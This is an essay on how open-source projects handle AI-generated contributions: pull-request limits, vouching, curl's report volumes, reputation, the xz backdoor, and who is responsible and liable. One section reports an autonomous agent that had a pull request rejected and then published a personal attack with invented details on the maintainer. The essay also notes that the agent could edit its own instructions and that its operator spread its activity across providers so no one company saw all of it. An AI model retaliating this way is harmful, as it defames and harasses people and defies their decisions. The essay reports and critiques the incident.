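Maintainers who can't judge every contribution can limit who contributes, or how much each person may send. This turns part of the decision about what to accept back into access control. If the platform refuses Dana's pull request because she is new to the project, nobody finds out whether her cache works. The maintainers save the time a review would take, but they also reject some good work without seeing it.

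### The devices

| Device | What triggers it | Who decides | How a newcomer gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests turned off | Anyone tries to open one | The project's administrators, once for everybody | There is no way through on the platform. |
| Collaborators only | A person without write access tries to open a pull request | The maintainers, who choose the collaborators | The maintainers give the newcomer write access. |
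| Cap on open pull requests | A person without write access reaches the limit | The maintainers set the number | Below the cap, nobody's permission is needed. |
| Issue first | A pull request has no accepted issue behind it | The maintainer who accepts the issue | The newcomer proposes the change first, or picks an accepted issue. |
| Vouching | A person who isn't on the project's list opens a pull request | The maintainers, or whoever they authorise | The newcomer describes the planned change and asks for a vouch. |
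| Exemption from a cap | A person reaches the cap | The maintainers, by list or by rule | An old enough account may do; otherwise the newcomer needs merged work or a place on the list. |

GitHub introduced the first two as repository settings in February 2026. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) recommends turning pull requests off for mirrors and read-only code, which also hides existing pull requests. Under the collaborators-only setting, everyone can still read and comment. But GitHub defines a collaborator as someone with write access, so to let Dana propose one change, the maintainers would have to give her permission to change the repository directly, which is far more authority than she needs.

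In June, GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to issues, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). Chiang, a columnist, finds this more troubling than the limits on code, because issues are the main way for people who don't program to report problems.

The cap is milder. Since June, maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Anyone who reaches the limit must close one or wait for one to be merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list without giving them write access. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all its repositories, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization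 level* (2026) explains. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit.

The cap doesn't affect a newcomer with a single fix. A newcomer with several fixes depends on how fast the maintainers review pull requests, because one that waits two months for a review counts toward the cap for those two months. Chiang reports that since 28 October maintainers have also been able to automatically exempt accounts above a certain age or people with a certain number of merged pull requests in the repository.

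Under an issue-first rule, maintainers decide whether they want a change before they spend the much longer time needed to review its code. In an earlier version of its contribution guide, the Ghostty terminal project asked people who were unsure to open a discussion, which the maintainer could turn into an issue, so every issue was ready for anyone to work on. With such a rule, the spreadsheet library's maintainers could tell Dana in two sentences that caching belongs elsewhere, before her agent writes 400 lines.

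In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* raised the idea of requiring a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request. This would achieve little unless a maintainer had to accept the issue first, since an agent could open an issue and link to it seconds later.

Ghostty has since moved to vouching, using a system called Vouch by Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto. First-time contributors open a "Vouch Request" discussion and briefly describe what they want to change and why. Ghostty tells them to write this in their own voice, without AI. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", the contributor can submit pull requests. The software automatically closes any from people without a vouch.

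According to Vouch's documentation, the check lets through bots and collaborators with write access. An agent that uses Dana's account isn't exempt as a bot, because the check looks up Dana. Projects can also block someone by "denouncing" them. In his launch statement, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), Hashimoto leaves each project to decide who gets a vouch and how.

### What is known about the effects

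GitHub's own account of the caps is Moraes and Wolf (2026), in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Despite the title, it contains no figures from before and after. The evidence is testimony from three maintainers, which GitHub chose and published the day after it announced the feature:

- Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again, because they know nobody has just opened five or ten bad ones. He expects it to help with the backlog. In May, AutoGPT had about 150 open pull requests, many of them written by agents, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*.
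- Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says enthusiastic users had long sent batches of near-identical changes and that AI made this worse. The cap lets the project keep taking outside work at a level it can handle.
- Vincent Koc of OpenClaw is glad of a ready-made tool, because the project had to build its own bots against spam. OpenClaw welcomes AI pull requests, so the cap evidently also appeals to projects with no objection to AI.

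DataFusion, which Lamb helps maintain, introduced a cap on pull requests after contributors had sent ten or more in a single day. Lamb gives no figures on the cap's effect.

GitHub's *Maintainer Month Update* says its per-user cap on pull requests targets a small number of users who open many in a short time. If twenty pull requests arrive, as they did at Kyverno, a cap of three stops seventeen when one operator sent them all, but none when each came from a different operator. Moraes and Wolf concede that the cap also does nothing about a person who sends pull requests to hundreds of repositories, and GitHub is exploring other controls for that.

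Measuring how much a cap harms newcomers would require comparing how many first-time contributors got a change merged before and after the cap, in projects with and without one. GitHub has the data, but none of the accounts above makes this comparison.

### curl: from bad reports to too many good ones

The curl project has published better figures, though they concern security reports, and curl's measure was to remove a reward. From April 2019, curl paid people who found vulnerabilities. According to Chiang, the programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent reports.

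Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, wrote at the time that never-ending slop took "a serious mental toll" and was sometimes slow to debunk. The table combines figures from his posts over the following months:

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
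| February 2026, after the bounty ended | Sharply down | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day, 4–5 times the 2024 rate | No figure |
| July 2026 | None accepted | None |

The change seemed to work at first. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that reports had gone down, though it was too early to draw conclusions and some slop had already reached the new inbox. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the flow had "dried out substantially" by the end of the month. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub, and he suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

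Then both the volume and the quality of reports went up. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation than the end of the bounty, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him in what he calls an unscientific poll that they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may still have discouraged some of the worst senders, but nobody can say how many without a comparable project that kept paying.

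The number of reports has doubled and the share confirmed has tripled, so there are about six times as many real vulnerabilities. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. In May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, which Stenberg wrote was as many as arrived in two months two years earlier. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he spends almost all his days on such reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

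Most of the reports were worth reading, so a better filter against slop wouldn't have helped. The maintainers tried measures that don't depend on quality, and in July they took no vulnerability reports at all. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the team recovered and had time for pull requests again. No paying customer complained. He admits that nobody knows yet whether attackers benefited, and he expected a backlog of reports in August.

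From 26 October, curl asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read public reports, so the team still handles serious vulnerabilities in private.

The maintainers also sought more reports by enrolling curl in an Anthropic service that scans open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, they received 45 findings in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five as real vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. The other four identified no real problem, and one of them recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

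Pull requests were never such a burden for curl. Chiang reports that nobody there reviews one until it has passed all 200 automated jobs, which check the contribution rather than the contributor. Security reports are harder to check this way, although AI tools now often supply a working demonstration of the flaw.

### Reputation is a weak guide to the next contribution

A platform can instantly check an account's age or number of merged pull requests, but these are weak evidence of whether a particular change is good. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a contributor who had been almost inactive on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before sending three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the fixes, and they were correct. Neil, who maintains the project, suspected that the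 contributor wanted them for a CV and closed all three without comment, while admitting that this may have been unreasonable.

An exemption based on account age would probably have covered that contributor. A rule that counts merged pull requests might have covered them too if Neil had merged the three fixes, even though these only corrected spelling. A good programmer who opened an account last week would fail both tests.

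People also have more reason to collect a signal once it brings privileges. Vouch keeps its list in a plain text file, and one developer has already built an index that gathers these files from across GitHub and scores each person. According to rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, vouches from popular projects count for more, and the plan is to let other projects approve contributors automatically. But a vouch from Ghostty may mean only that a maintainer liked one proposal for a terminal program, which is poor evidence that the contributor can design a cache for spreadsheets.

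The best argument for using reputation is that it can save time without being accurate, as long as maintainers use it only to decide what to read first. Stenberg suspects that curl will eventually need to consider how reporters have behaved in other projects. Qi and colleagues found much higher merge rates where a project had already merged work from the same agent, which suggests that a track record is somewhat informative. As with AI detectors, a mistake does little harm when it only changes the reading order, but if maintainers use reputation to close pull requests unread, the project loses good changes without anyone noticing.

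Reports from outsiders can be very valuable. Before curl enrolled in Anthropic's scanning service, a researcher at the company who had used the scanner reported the worst vulnerability that curl fixed in 2026. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

### How newcomers lose their way in

GitHub acknowledged in February that restrictions "can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith", and gave this as the reason for making them optional. Lamb calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem, since people need a track record to get reviewed but can't build one without reviews, and is confident that motivated contributors will find a way. That may be true of the most determined, but a project's records don't show the people who give up, so maintainers can easily underestimate how many there are.

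Robles and German point out that projects need new contributors to replace lost knowledge and to become the next maintainers. A project that turns newcomers away saves review time immediately, but it may not discover the shortage until its current maintainers leave, which could be years later.

Some projects try to keep contribution open to newcomers by setting tasks aside for learners. Many label small, well-explained problems "good first issue", and Ghostty's earlier guide marked them "contributor friendly". These problems are also the easiest for an agent to solve. LLVM's AI policy therefore forbids people to fix its "good first issues" with AI tools, because the project leaves them open for someone to learn from.

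This protection relies on honesty, and people who want a merged pull request more than they want to learn have a reason to cheat. Automatic exemptions add to that reason, because the easy issues become the quickest way to earn an exemption. A project that reserves tasks is also betting on people, as Zig does, because a maintainer's own agent might close the issue in minutes.

Lamb doubts that the bet is still worth making. People used to learn programming from maintainers' feedback, but Lamb thinks they can now learn faster from AI tools than from overworked volunteers. This is plausible for learning a programming language or a common technique, but less so for learning why a particular project is designed the way it is. A future maintainer needs to know those reasons, and nobody has written many of them down.

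### Actual users first

Lamb's alternative is to rank pull requests. Those from people who use the software come first, then those from past contributors, those that other contributors have already approved, and those from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. The argument for putting users first is that they know which changes would be useful, can judge what their agent produces, and have a reason to keep going until the fix works.

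Giving priority to people who use the software helps some newcomers. Dana has never contributed to the spreadsheet library, but she uses it every day and has a file that opens slowly. She would go ahead of a stranger with a ten-year-old account and no need for spreadsheets. Under the collaborators-only setting, she couldn't submit anything. Priority for users disadvantages people who pick a project to learn or to be noticed, including the students open source used to welcome.

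A platform can't easily verify that someone is a user, so the ranking would work badly as an automatic rule. It works as an informal practice because maintainers can follow up on doubtful claims.

Lamb's third group suggests that newcomers could also start by reviewing. If approval from other contributors moves a pull request forward, then reviewing is valuable work, and newcomers can do some of it. Chiang argues that outsiders should help review changes, write tests that reproduce a problem and describe faults clearly, and that projects should credit them for it. GitHub likewise wants to show maintainers who has consistently sorted issues, as a sign that the person understands the project. Newcomers who start this way shorten the queue. However, an agent can also produce a hundred plausible reviews, which somebody would then have to check.

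### Trusted accounts can do harm

Established contributors can also be malicious. The best-known example is in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins. Every restriction in the table except a complete shutdown of pull requests would have let Jia Tan contribute, and even a shutdown wouldn't have stopped a co-maintainer with write access.

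Chiang pairs the xz case with Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages, because in both cases the malicious releases came from accounts that people already trusted. The xz maintainer trusted someone who had planned to betray him, while the worm stole the credentials of honest developers. Vouching can't prevent either kind of attack. A vouch records what a maintainer thought of someone when they gave it, and it stays on the list even if that person's intentions change or a thief takes over the account.

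Defenders of the limits can reply that the limits are meant to save time, not to stop a patient attacker. Chiang mostly agrees, but worries about projects that treat them as a security measure anyway. The danger grows if maintainers review a contributor's work less carefully once that person is on the list. GitHub's bypass list and Vouch only let people submit, so someone must still approve each change before it is merged. The collaborators-only setting is riskier because a project has to give write access to each person it admits, and with it some of the power that Jia Tan abused. Such a project can reduce the risk by requiring a second person's approval for every merge and release, including those by its most trusted members.

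## Who answers when a rule is broken

Suppose the maintainers of the spreadsheet library merge Dana's cache after she adds a check of each file's size and modification time. Months later, a small firm pays a supplier twice because the library returned old numbers. A script had changed a file, read it and changed it again within one second, without altering its length. The firm's storage system records times only to the second, so the cache treated the file as unchanged.

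When people ask who is responsible for this, they may mean any of four things:

- **Explanation.** Someone has to say what the code was meant to do and why it failed.
- **Repair.** Someone has to fix the cache and publish a new release.
- **Sanction.** Someone may deserve a penalty, such as a ban from the project.
- **Damages.** Someone may owe the firm money under the law.

AI policies tend to cover all four with a phrase such as "the contributor is responsible", but they can fall on different people:

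| Party | Explanation | Repair | Sanction | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Can explain the change, if they understand it | Can fix it, but may have left | Can lose access and reputation | Unlikely for an honest mistake in free software |
| Operator | Can explain the agent's instructions and permissions | Can stop the agent and withdraw what it published | Can suffer one only if someone finds them | The likeliest target if the agent harms someone directly |
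| Maintainer who merged | Can explain why the project accepted it | Usually does the work in practice | Can lose users' trust or the right to merge | Unlikely for a volunteer |
| Tool's maker | Can explain how the tool behaves in general | Can correct the tool, but not every project that used it | Can lose customers | Possible if a defective commercial product injures someone |
| Hosting platform | Can say which account acted, and when | Can remove content | Can lose users | Mostly protected until it learns of illegal content |
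| Foundation | Can explain its policy | Can organise or pay for a fix | Can lose members and donors | Depends on its legal role |

Dana is both submitter and operator. In the double-payment case, she would explain the cache and a maintainer would probably fix it. Nobody would deserve a ban, and the firm would probably bear its own loss.

### Why the agent can't answer

Dana's agent could write a clear explanation of the fault and a correct fix within minutes, but it can't have an obligation to provide either. If Dana deletes the agent or switches to another model, she is the only one the maintainers can ask for an explanation or a fix.

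Sanctions work by taking away something a person wants to keep, such as a reputation built over years. A ban blocks an agent's account, but its operator can restart the agent under another name. An agent with a memory might record the ban and avoid the project, but the operator decides whether it keeps that memory.

Damages have to be owed by a legal person with the money to pay them. An agent isn't a legal person and, as Manita and Amari note, has no liability that anyone could insure. Companies can owe damages, even though they aren't human, because the law lets them own property and be sued. Legislators could in principle give agents a similar legal status, but someone would still have to supply the money.

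### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent submitted work to matplotlib that nobody took responsibility for. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, used the account crabby-rathbun, and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, found that one way of combining arrays of numbers was faster than another. He measured the gain, described the solution in an issue and left the change for a beginner to make. He writes in his follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, that preparing the issue took longer than making the change himself would have.

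The agent made the change in three places and opened a pull request. Shambaugh closed it because the issue was for human contributors and matplotlib bars agents from interacting directly with the project. The agent looked up his earlier contributions and published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then linked to the post from the closed pull request and, according to Willison, added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

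Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the post called him insecure and afraid of competition, presented invented details as fact and used personal information found online. In its own account of the dispute, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed its steps under the heading "Counterattack" and complained that the project had merged a 25% speedup by Shambaugh but closed "my 36% speedup". The 36% was Shambaugh's own measurement, and the pull request's description, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, credits it to the issue he had written.

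The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw after the attack took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account.

Manita and Amari say the agent opened the pull request on 9 February, but the preserved copy gives 10 February. The later date fits the agent's activity record better. Shambaugh's third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, reports that the agent worked without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He places the pull request within the same stretch, and 10 February was a Tuesday. That would put the closure and the attack on Wednesday 11 February. For the agent's pull request to SymPy, Manita and Amari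 imply 11 February in one passage and give 12 February in another.

### What became known of the operator

About six days after the attack, someone wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, claiming to be the agent's operator. Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, quotes the message at length. The writer called the agent a "social experiment" and said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the backlash, they said, they told the agent, "you should act more professional".

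The file that defined the agent's personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. He supports the first explanation by citing the activity at all hours, the speed of the research, and the difference between the agent's style and the operator's. But nobody has verified who the operator is, and the agent's full logs aren't public.

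He adds that the exact answer doesn't change much for everyone else, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. But it would matter a lot for blame, because an operator who ordered the attack was harassing someone, while one who ignored the agent was careless.

The operator could have required approval before each post, denied the agent access to the blog, or shut the agent down during the six days after the attack. Someone using the agent's account was therefore wrong to defend the operator by saying that people can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions.

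Of the four kinds of responsibility, only explanation partly worked, and it came late from an anonymous person. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online, so the repair was incomplete. Nobody had been identified to sanction or sue. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon became inactive.

Two episodes involving people who could be identified went differently. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh calls this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame. In March, a researcher opened issues on SymPy while testing tools that detect bugs automatically. The researcher later apologised by name on SymPy's mailing list in *Intent and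 transparency about my research on automated regression testing* (Fu, 2026). Oscar Benjamin, a SymPy developer, thanked Fu for the explanation but replied that an email was not enough.

### SymPy's policy assumed a person

A few weeks before the agent's pull request, SymPy merged a policy on AI contributions that required contributors to understand and defend their work. Benjamin had started a discussion about poor AI-generated pull requests in October 2025, and Jason Moore had drafted the policy in January 2026.

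SymPy's developers recognised the account and rejected the pull request, but the discussion showed the gap in their policy. On 13 February, Jassem Manita proposed a clause restricting autonomous agents and a checkbox to confirm that a human had checked the work. On 9 March, the project closed the proposal without merging it, and the related issue was still open on 7 May.

Two neighbouring projects have since dealt with the gap. SciPy's *AI Policy*, largely based on SymPy's, doesn't permit an agent to write code and submit it autonomously, and NumPy's *AI Policy* has the same clause. The clause gives maintainers a clear reason to close a pull request like the one matplotlib's maintainers closed, but it doesn't help them find the operator if the agent then causes trouble elsewhere.

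### Scoring six policies

Manita is also one of the two researchers who compared the AI policies of SymPy, LLVM, matplotlib, the OpenInfra Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation. They gave each policy a score from 0 to 5 on six dimensions:

| Dimension | SymPy | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
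| Responsibility | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainer workload | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 30** | **12** | **20** | **18** | **18** | **10** | **7** |

A score of 0 means the policy doesn't mention the subject, 1 that it only acknowledges it, and 2 that it makes a recommendation. A mandatory rule scores 3, or 4 if it also explicitly addresses autonomous agents. A score of 5 also requires a way to verify or enforce the rule.

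In the comparison, only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly address agents that act alone. The two foundations with the lowest totals have detailed licensing guidance but no rule on human oversight, while SymPy and matplotlib have the opposite pattern. Manita and Amari suggest that foundations worry most about legal liability and projects about reviewers' time.

The totals are less reliable, partly because the scores don't follow the scale. OpenInfra, Apache and the Linux Foundation each get 4 for licensing, a score reserved for rules that address autonomous agents, but Manita and Amari find that none of these policies does. OpenInfra's scores for disclosure and oversight have the same problem. Capping these scores at 3 would lower OpenInfra's total from 18 to 14, Apache's to 9 and the Linux Foundation's to 6. LLVM's top score for oversight also depends on an overly strict reading of its policy.

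Adding the scores is also a problem because a point for licensing can make up for a missing point on enforcement. Manita and Amari themselves argue that licensing and oversight policies solve different problems and don't belong on one scale, but a single "maturity" total combines them. They also advise repeating the scoring with independent coders before relying on it. That is especially important for SymPy's responsibility score, since Manita had proposed the amendment that would have raised it.

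### What the EU AI Act does and doesn't require

Manita and Amari also compare the policies with the EU AI Act. They conclude that LLVM's requirement that contributors be able to answer questions about their work is stricter than the Act's Article 14 on human oversight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The same is true of the transparency duties in Article 13 and most of the cited provisions on providers and deployers. An agent that fixes bugs in a plotting library would not normally be high-risk. LLVM's requirement that contributors understand a particular patch also differs from Article 14's requirement that companies design AI systems people can oversee. LLVM's rule can therefore be demanding without going beyond Article 14, which doesn't apply to its contributors.

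The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system. An agent therefore can't be a deployer, though Manita and Amari also write that the Act can't handle a case in which it is one. The real gap is that the definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who runs an agent as a social experiment may well fall into that group.

They also cite Article 5's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and argue that it protects an AI system's users but not its targets. The article isn't limited to users, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and nothing suggests that the agent exploited any of these in Shambaugh.

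### What projects do to offenders

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against AI slop in the 281 policies they studied. Of these countermeasures, 48.4% were closing pull requests aggressively, 20.8% were banning or blocking users, and 13.8% were barring fully autonomous agents. These are shares of countermeasures, not policies, and most of the policies may never mention a ban. Some projects also publicly denounce offenders.

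Closing a pull request is hardly a punishment, because any contributor can have work turned down. It saves time, and maintainers don't have to establish that anyone did wrong. A ban implies fault and also excludes the person's later work, even when it is good.

The FreeRADIUS project, which makes software that controls who may log in to a network, bans people from its repository if they submit AI work that is clearly untested (DeKok, 2026, *Policy on AI Agents*). This rule is sensible because maintainers can often show that code doesn't run but can rarely prove that a model wrote it.

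A ban matters much more to a programmer with ten years of public work under one name than to someone who created a GitHub account last week to send out patches in bulk, who can open another in a few minutes with an email address. A mistaken ban therefore does the most harm to people who have behaved well for a long time, which is a reason to warn them first.

Bans can still help when new accounts are easy to create. Many people who send careless AI patches want them on their public record, for instance to show an employer, and they can't easily build a record across a series of discarded accounts. A ban also ends the argument with that account and saves the maintainers from reading its future pull requests.

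One project's ban doesn't protect other projects. After matplotlib closed a pull request from the agent crabby-rathbun, the agent kept submitting changes elsewhere. A platform can remove an account from every project at once, and matplotlib's policy allows maintainers to report harmful users to GitHub. But removal can destroy evidence, so Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of the incident.

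### Who owes damages for faulty code?

Almost every open-source licence states that the software comes without a warranty and that its authors aren't liable for harm. These disclaimers don't protect everyone in every country, but they are one reason the firm that paid twice would have a weak claim against Dana or the maintainers.

In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

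If a company built the spreadsheet library into an app that calculates insulin doses, and a patient was injured because the app used old numbers, the patient could claim compensation from the company. The volunteers who wrote the library would not be liable under the directive. The firm that paid its supplier twice couldn't use the directive, because it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data but doesn't cover businesses' financial losses.

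The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with security rather than compensation. It puts the main duties on manufacturers, who must check the open-source components they build into their products. It puts lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act. The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

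Both laws apply the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Together they place most of the legal burden on companies that sell products, so those companies have a reason to care how the projects they depend on review AI contributions. They could pay for some of that review.

### Who owes damages for what an agent does?

When an agent harms someone directly, as in the attack on Shambaugh, the victim usually has to rely on older rules about fault. AIhub, a website about AI research, says applying these rules involves identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting a breach of that duty to an injury. It argues that AI agents undermine all three steps.

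That is too sweeping for these two cases. If Shambaugh had known who the operator was, the other steps would have been fairly clear, because the operator let an agent publish anything and it published an attack on a named person. Everybody knows who submitted Dana's cache, but it is hard to show that she was careless, since a competent programmer could have missed the same fault.

Several decisions suggest that operators can't shift the blame to their software:

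- In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.
- In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against the AI company xAI over a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X.
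- Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The attack on Shambaugh was different because the agent presented it to the public as fact.

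None of these decisions involved an anonymous operator or a faulty contribution to an open-source project. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The platform is easier to find than the operator but harder to sue. GitHub hosted the agent's blog as well as its code. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, and EU law protects a hosting company until it knows about illegal content and fails to act. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a human takes responsibility for what they do. But GitHub doesn't normally verify that person's identity, so a victim may need a court order just to learn which email address or internet connection the operator used.

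### Should the submitter be fully responsible?

Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of the policies hold the human contributor accountable. Manita and Amari quote LLVM's policy, under which the contributor is "always the author" and "fully accountable". NumPy makes submitters responsible for avoiding copyright infringement.

Under this rule, maintainers know whom to ask and don't have to prove that AI was involved. Contributors can't excuse a bad patch by blaming the agent, so they have a reason to check their patches before sending them. They can often do this with less effort than anyone else, because they know what they asked the agent to do.

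Dana's cache shows the weakness of the full-responsibility rule. She read the code and tested it on edited files, but missed a fault that appears only when two changes of equal length happen within a second on certain storage systems. The maintainer who reviewed the cache missed it too. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Full responsibility could put Dana in that position. The copyright rule is harsher still, because she can't inspect what her agent's model was trained on.

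The rule can also direct blame away from the party best able to prevent a fault. Suppose the same model writes the same faulty timestamp check for 300 projects. Each project would hold a different contributor fully responsible, although the model's developer might prevent most later cases by correcting the model once. Maintainers can't force the developer to make that correction, but they can report the pattern.

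The rule becomes fairer if maintainers treat the four kinds of responsibility separately:

- **Explanation** can be strict. Dana chose to submit the cache, so she should be able to say what it does, whether or not she could have caught the fault.
- **Repair** should begin with her, but the project can't make her return if she has left.
- **Sanctions** should depend on her care and honesty. Skipping the required tests or inventing their results would justify a ban. Missing an obscure fault would not.
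- **Damages** are a matter for the courts, which a project's policy can't bind.

Maintainers don't have to investigate how careful each contributor was, because they can close a weak pull request without blaming anyone. They need evidence of fault only before they impose a penalty, and few cases should get that far.

The maintainer remains responsible even when the submitter is too. Users of the library trusted the project and had probably never heard of Dana. If the rule that "the contributor is fully accountable" made reviewers less careful, it would weaken the check that protects users.

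The rule achieves nothing when no submitter can be found. A maintainer who wanted an autonomous agent's patch could still review and test it and submit it under their own name. The project would then have someone to ask about the patch, but the maintainer would be taking on work for an operator who hadn't done any.

### Could delegation records identify the operator?

Maintainers often have to guess who or what is behind an account. In *PR descriptions being deleted* (2026), Aaron Meurer of SymPy suspects that when a pull request lacks the project's standard form, someone has usually opened it outside the website, most often with an AI agent. He notes that this doesn't mean the agent acted autonomously. In *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, another SymPy contributor describes an account that seemed to be a bot in one comment and a person in the next, and wants to be able to tell the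 bot from "the person controlling the bot".

A delegation token that names both would meet that wish. A project or platform could refuse submissions from agents without one. Manita and Amari propose similar measures, including labels for bot accounts, commits signed with a verifiable identity, and a way to report an account as an autonomous agent.

But crabby-rathbun had its own account and credentials, so it looked like an ordinary user on GitHub, and an operator who wants to stay hidden won't volunteer a record. A requirement that applied only to agents would be easy to evade, since an agent could pose as a person, and extending it to everyone would end anonymous contribution, which some people need for their safety or because of their employer.

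The name in the record also has to be traceable to a real person. Maintainers learn very little from an account opened with a throwaway email address. As a compromise, a trusted organisation could verify contributors' identities, give projects only pseudonyms, and reveal a name if a court orders it. Honest people could stay anonymous in public and victims could still sue, but the organisation might leak or misuse its list of identities.

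Even a complete record of what the operator had allowed would not show whether they had supervised the agent. In the matplotlib case, the operator had told the agent to write a blog and answer comments without asking. Those permissions probably covered the attack, so a record of them would support a claim that the operator was careless, but it wouldn't show that the operator had ordered the attack.

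A deposit could penalize rule-breaking without identifying anyone. A commenter under Shambaugh's fourth post suggested that projects charge AI agents the equivalent of $100 for each submission. If projects returned the money after an honest attempt, an anonymous operator would have something to lose. But agents could again pose as people to avoid paying, and if everyone had to pay, many newcomers couldn't afford to contribute. A second commenter said a determined agent might extort the money from somebody else.
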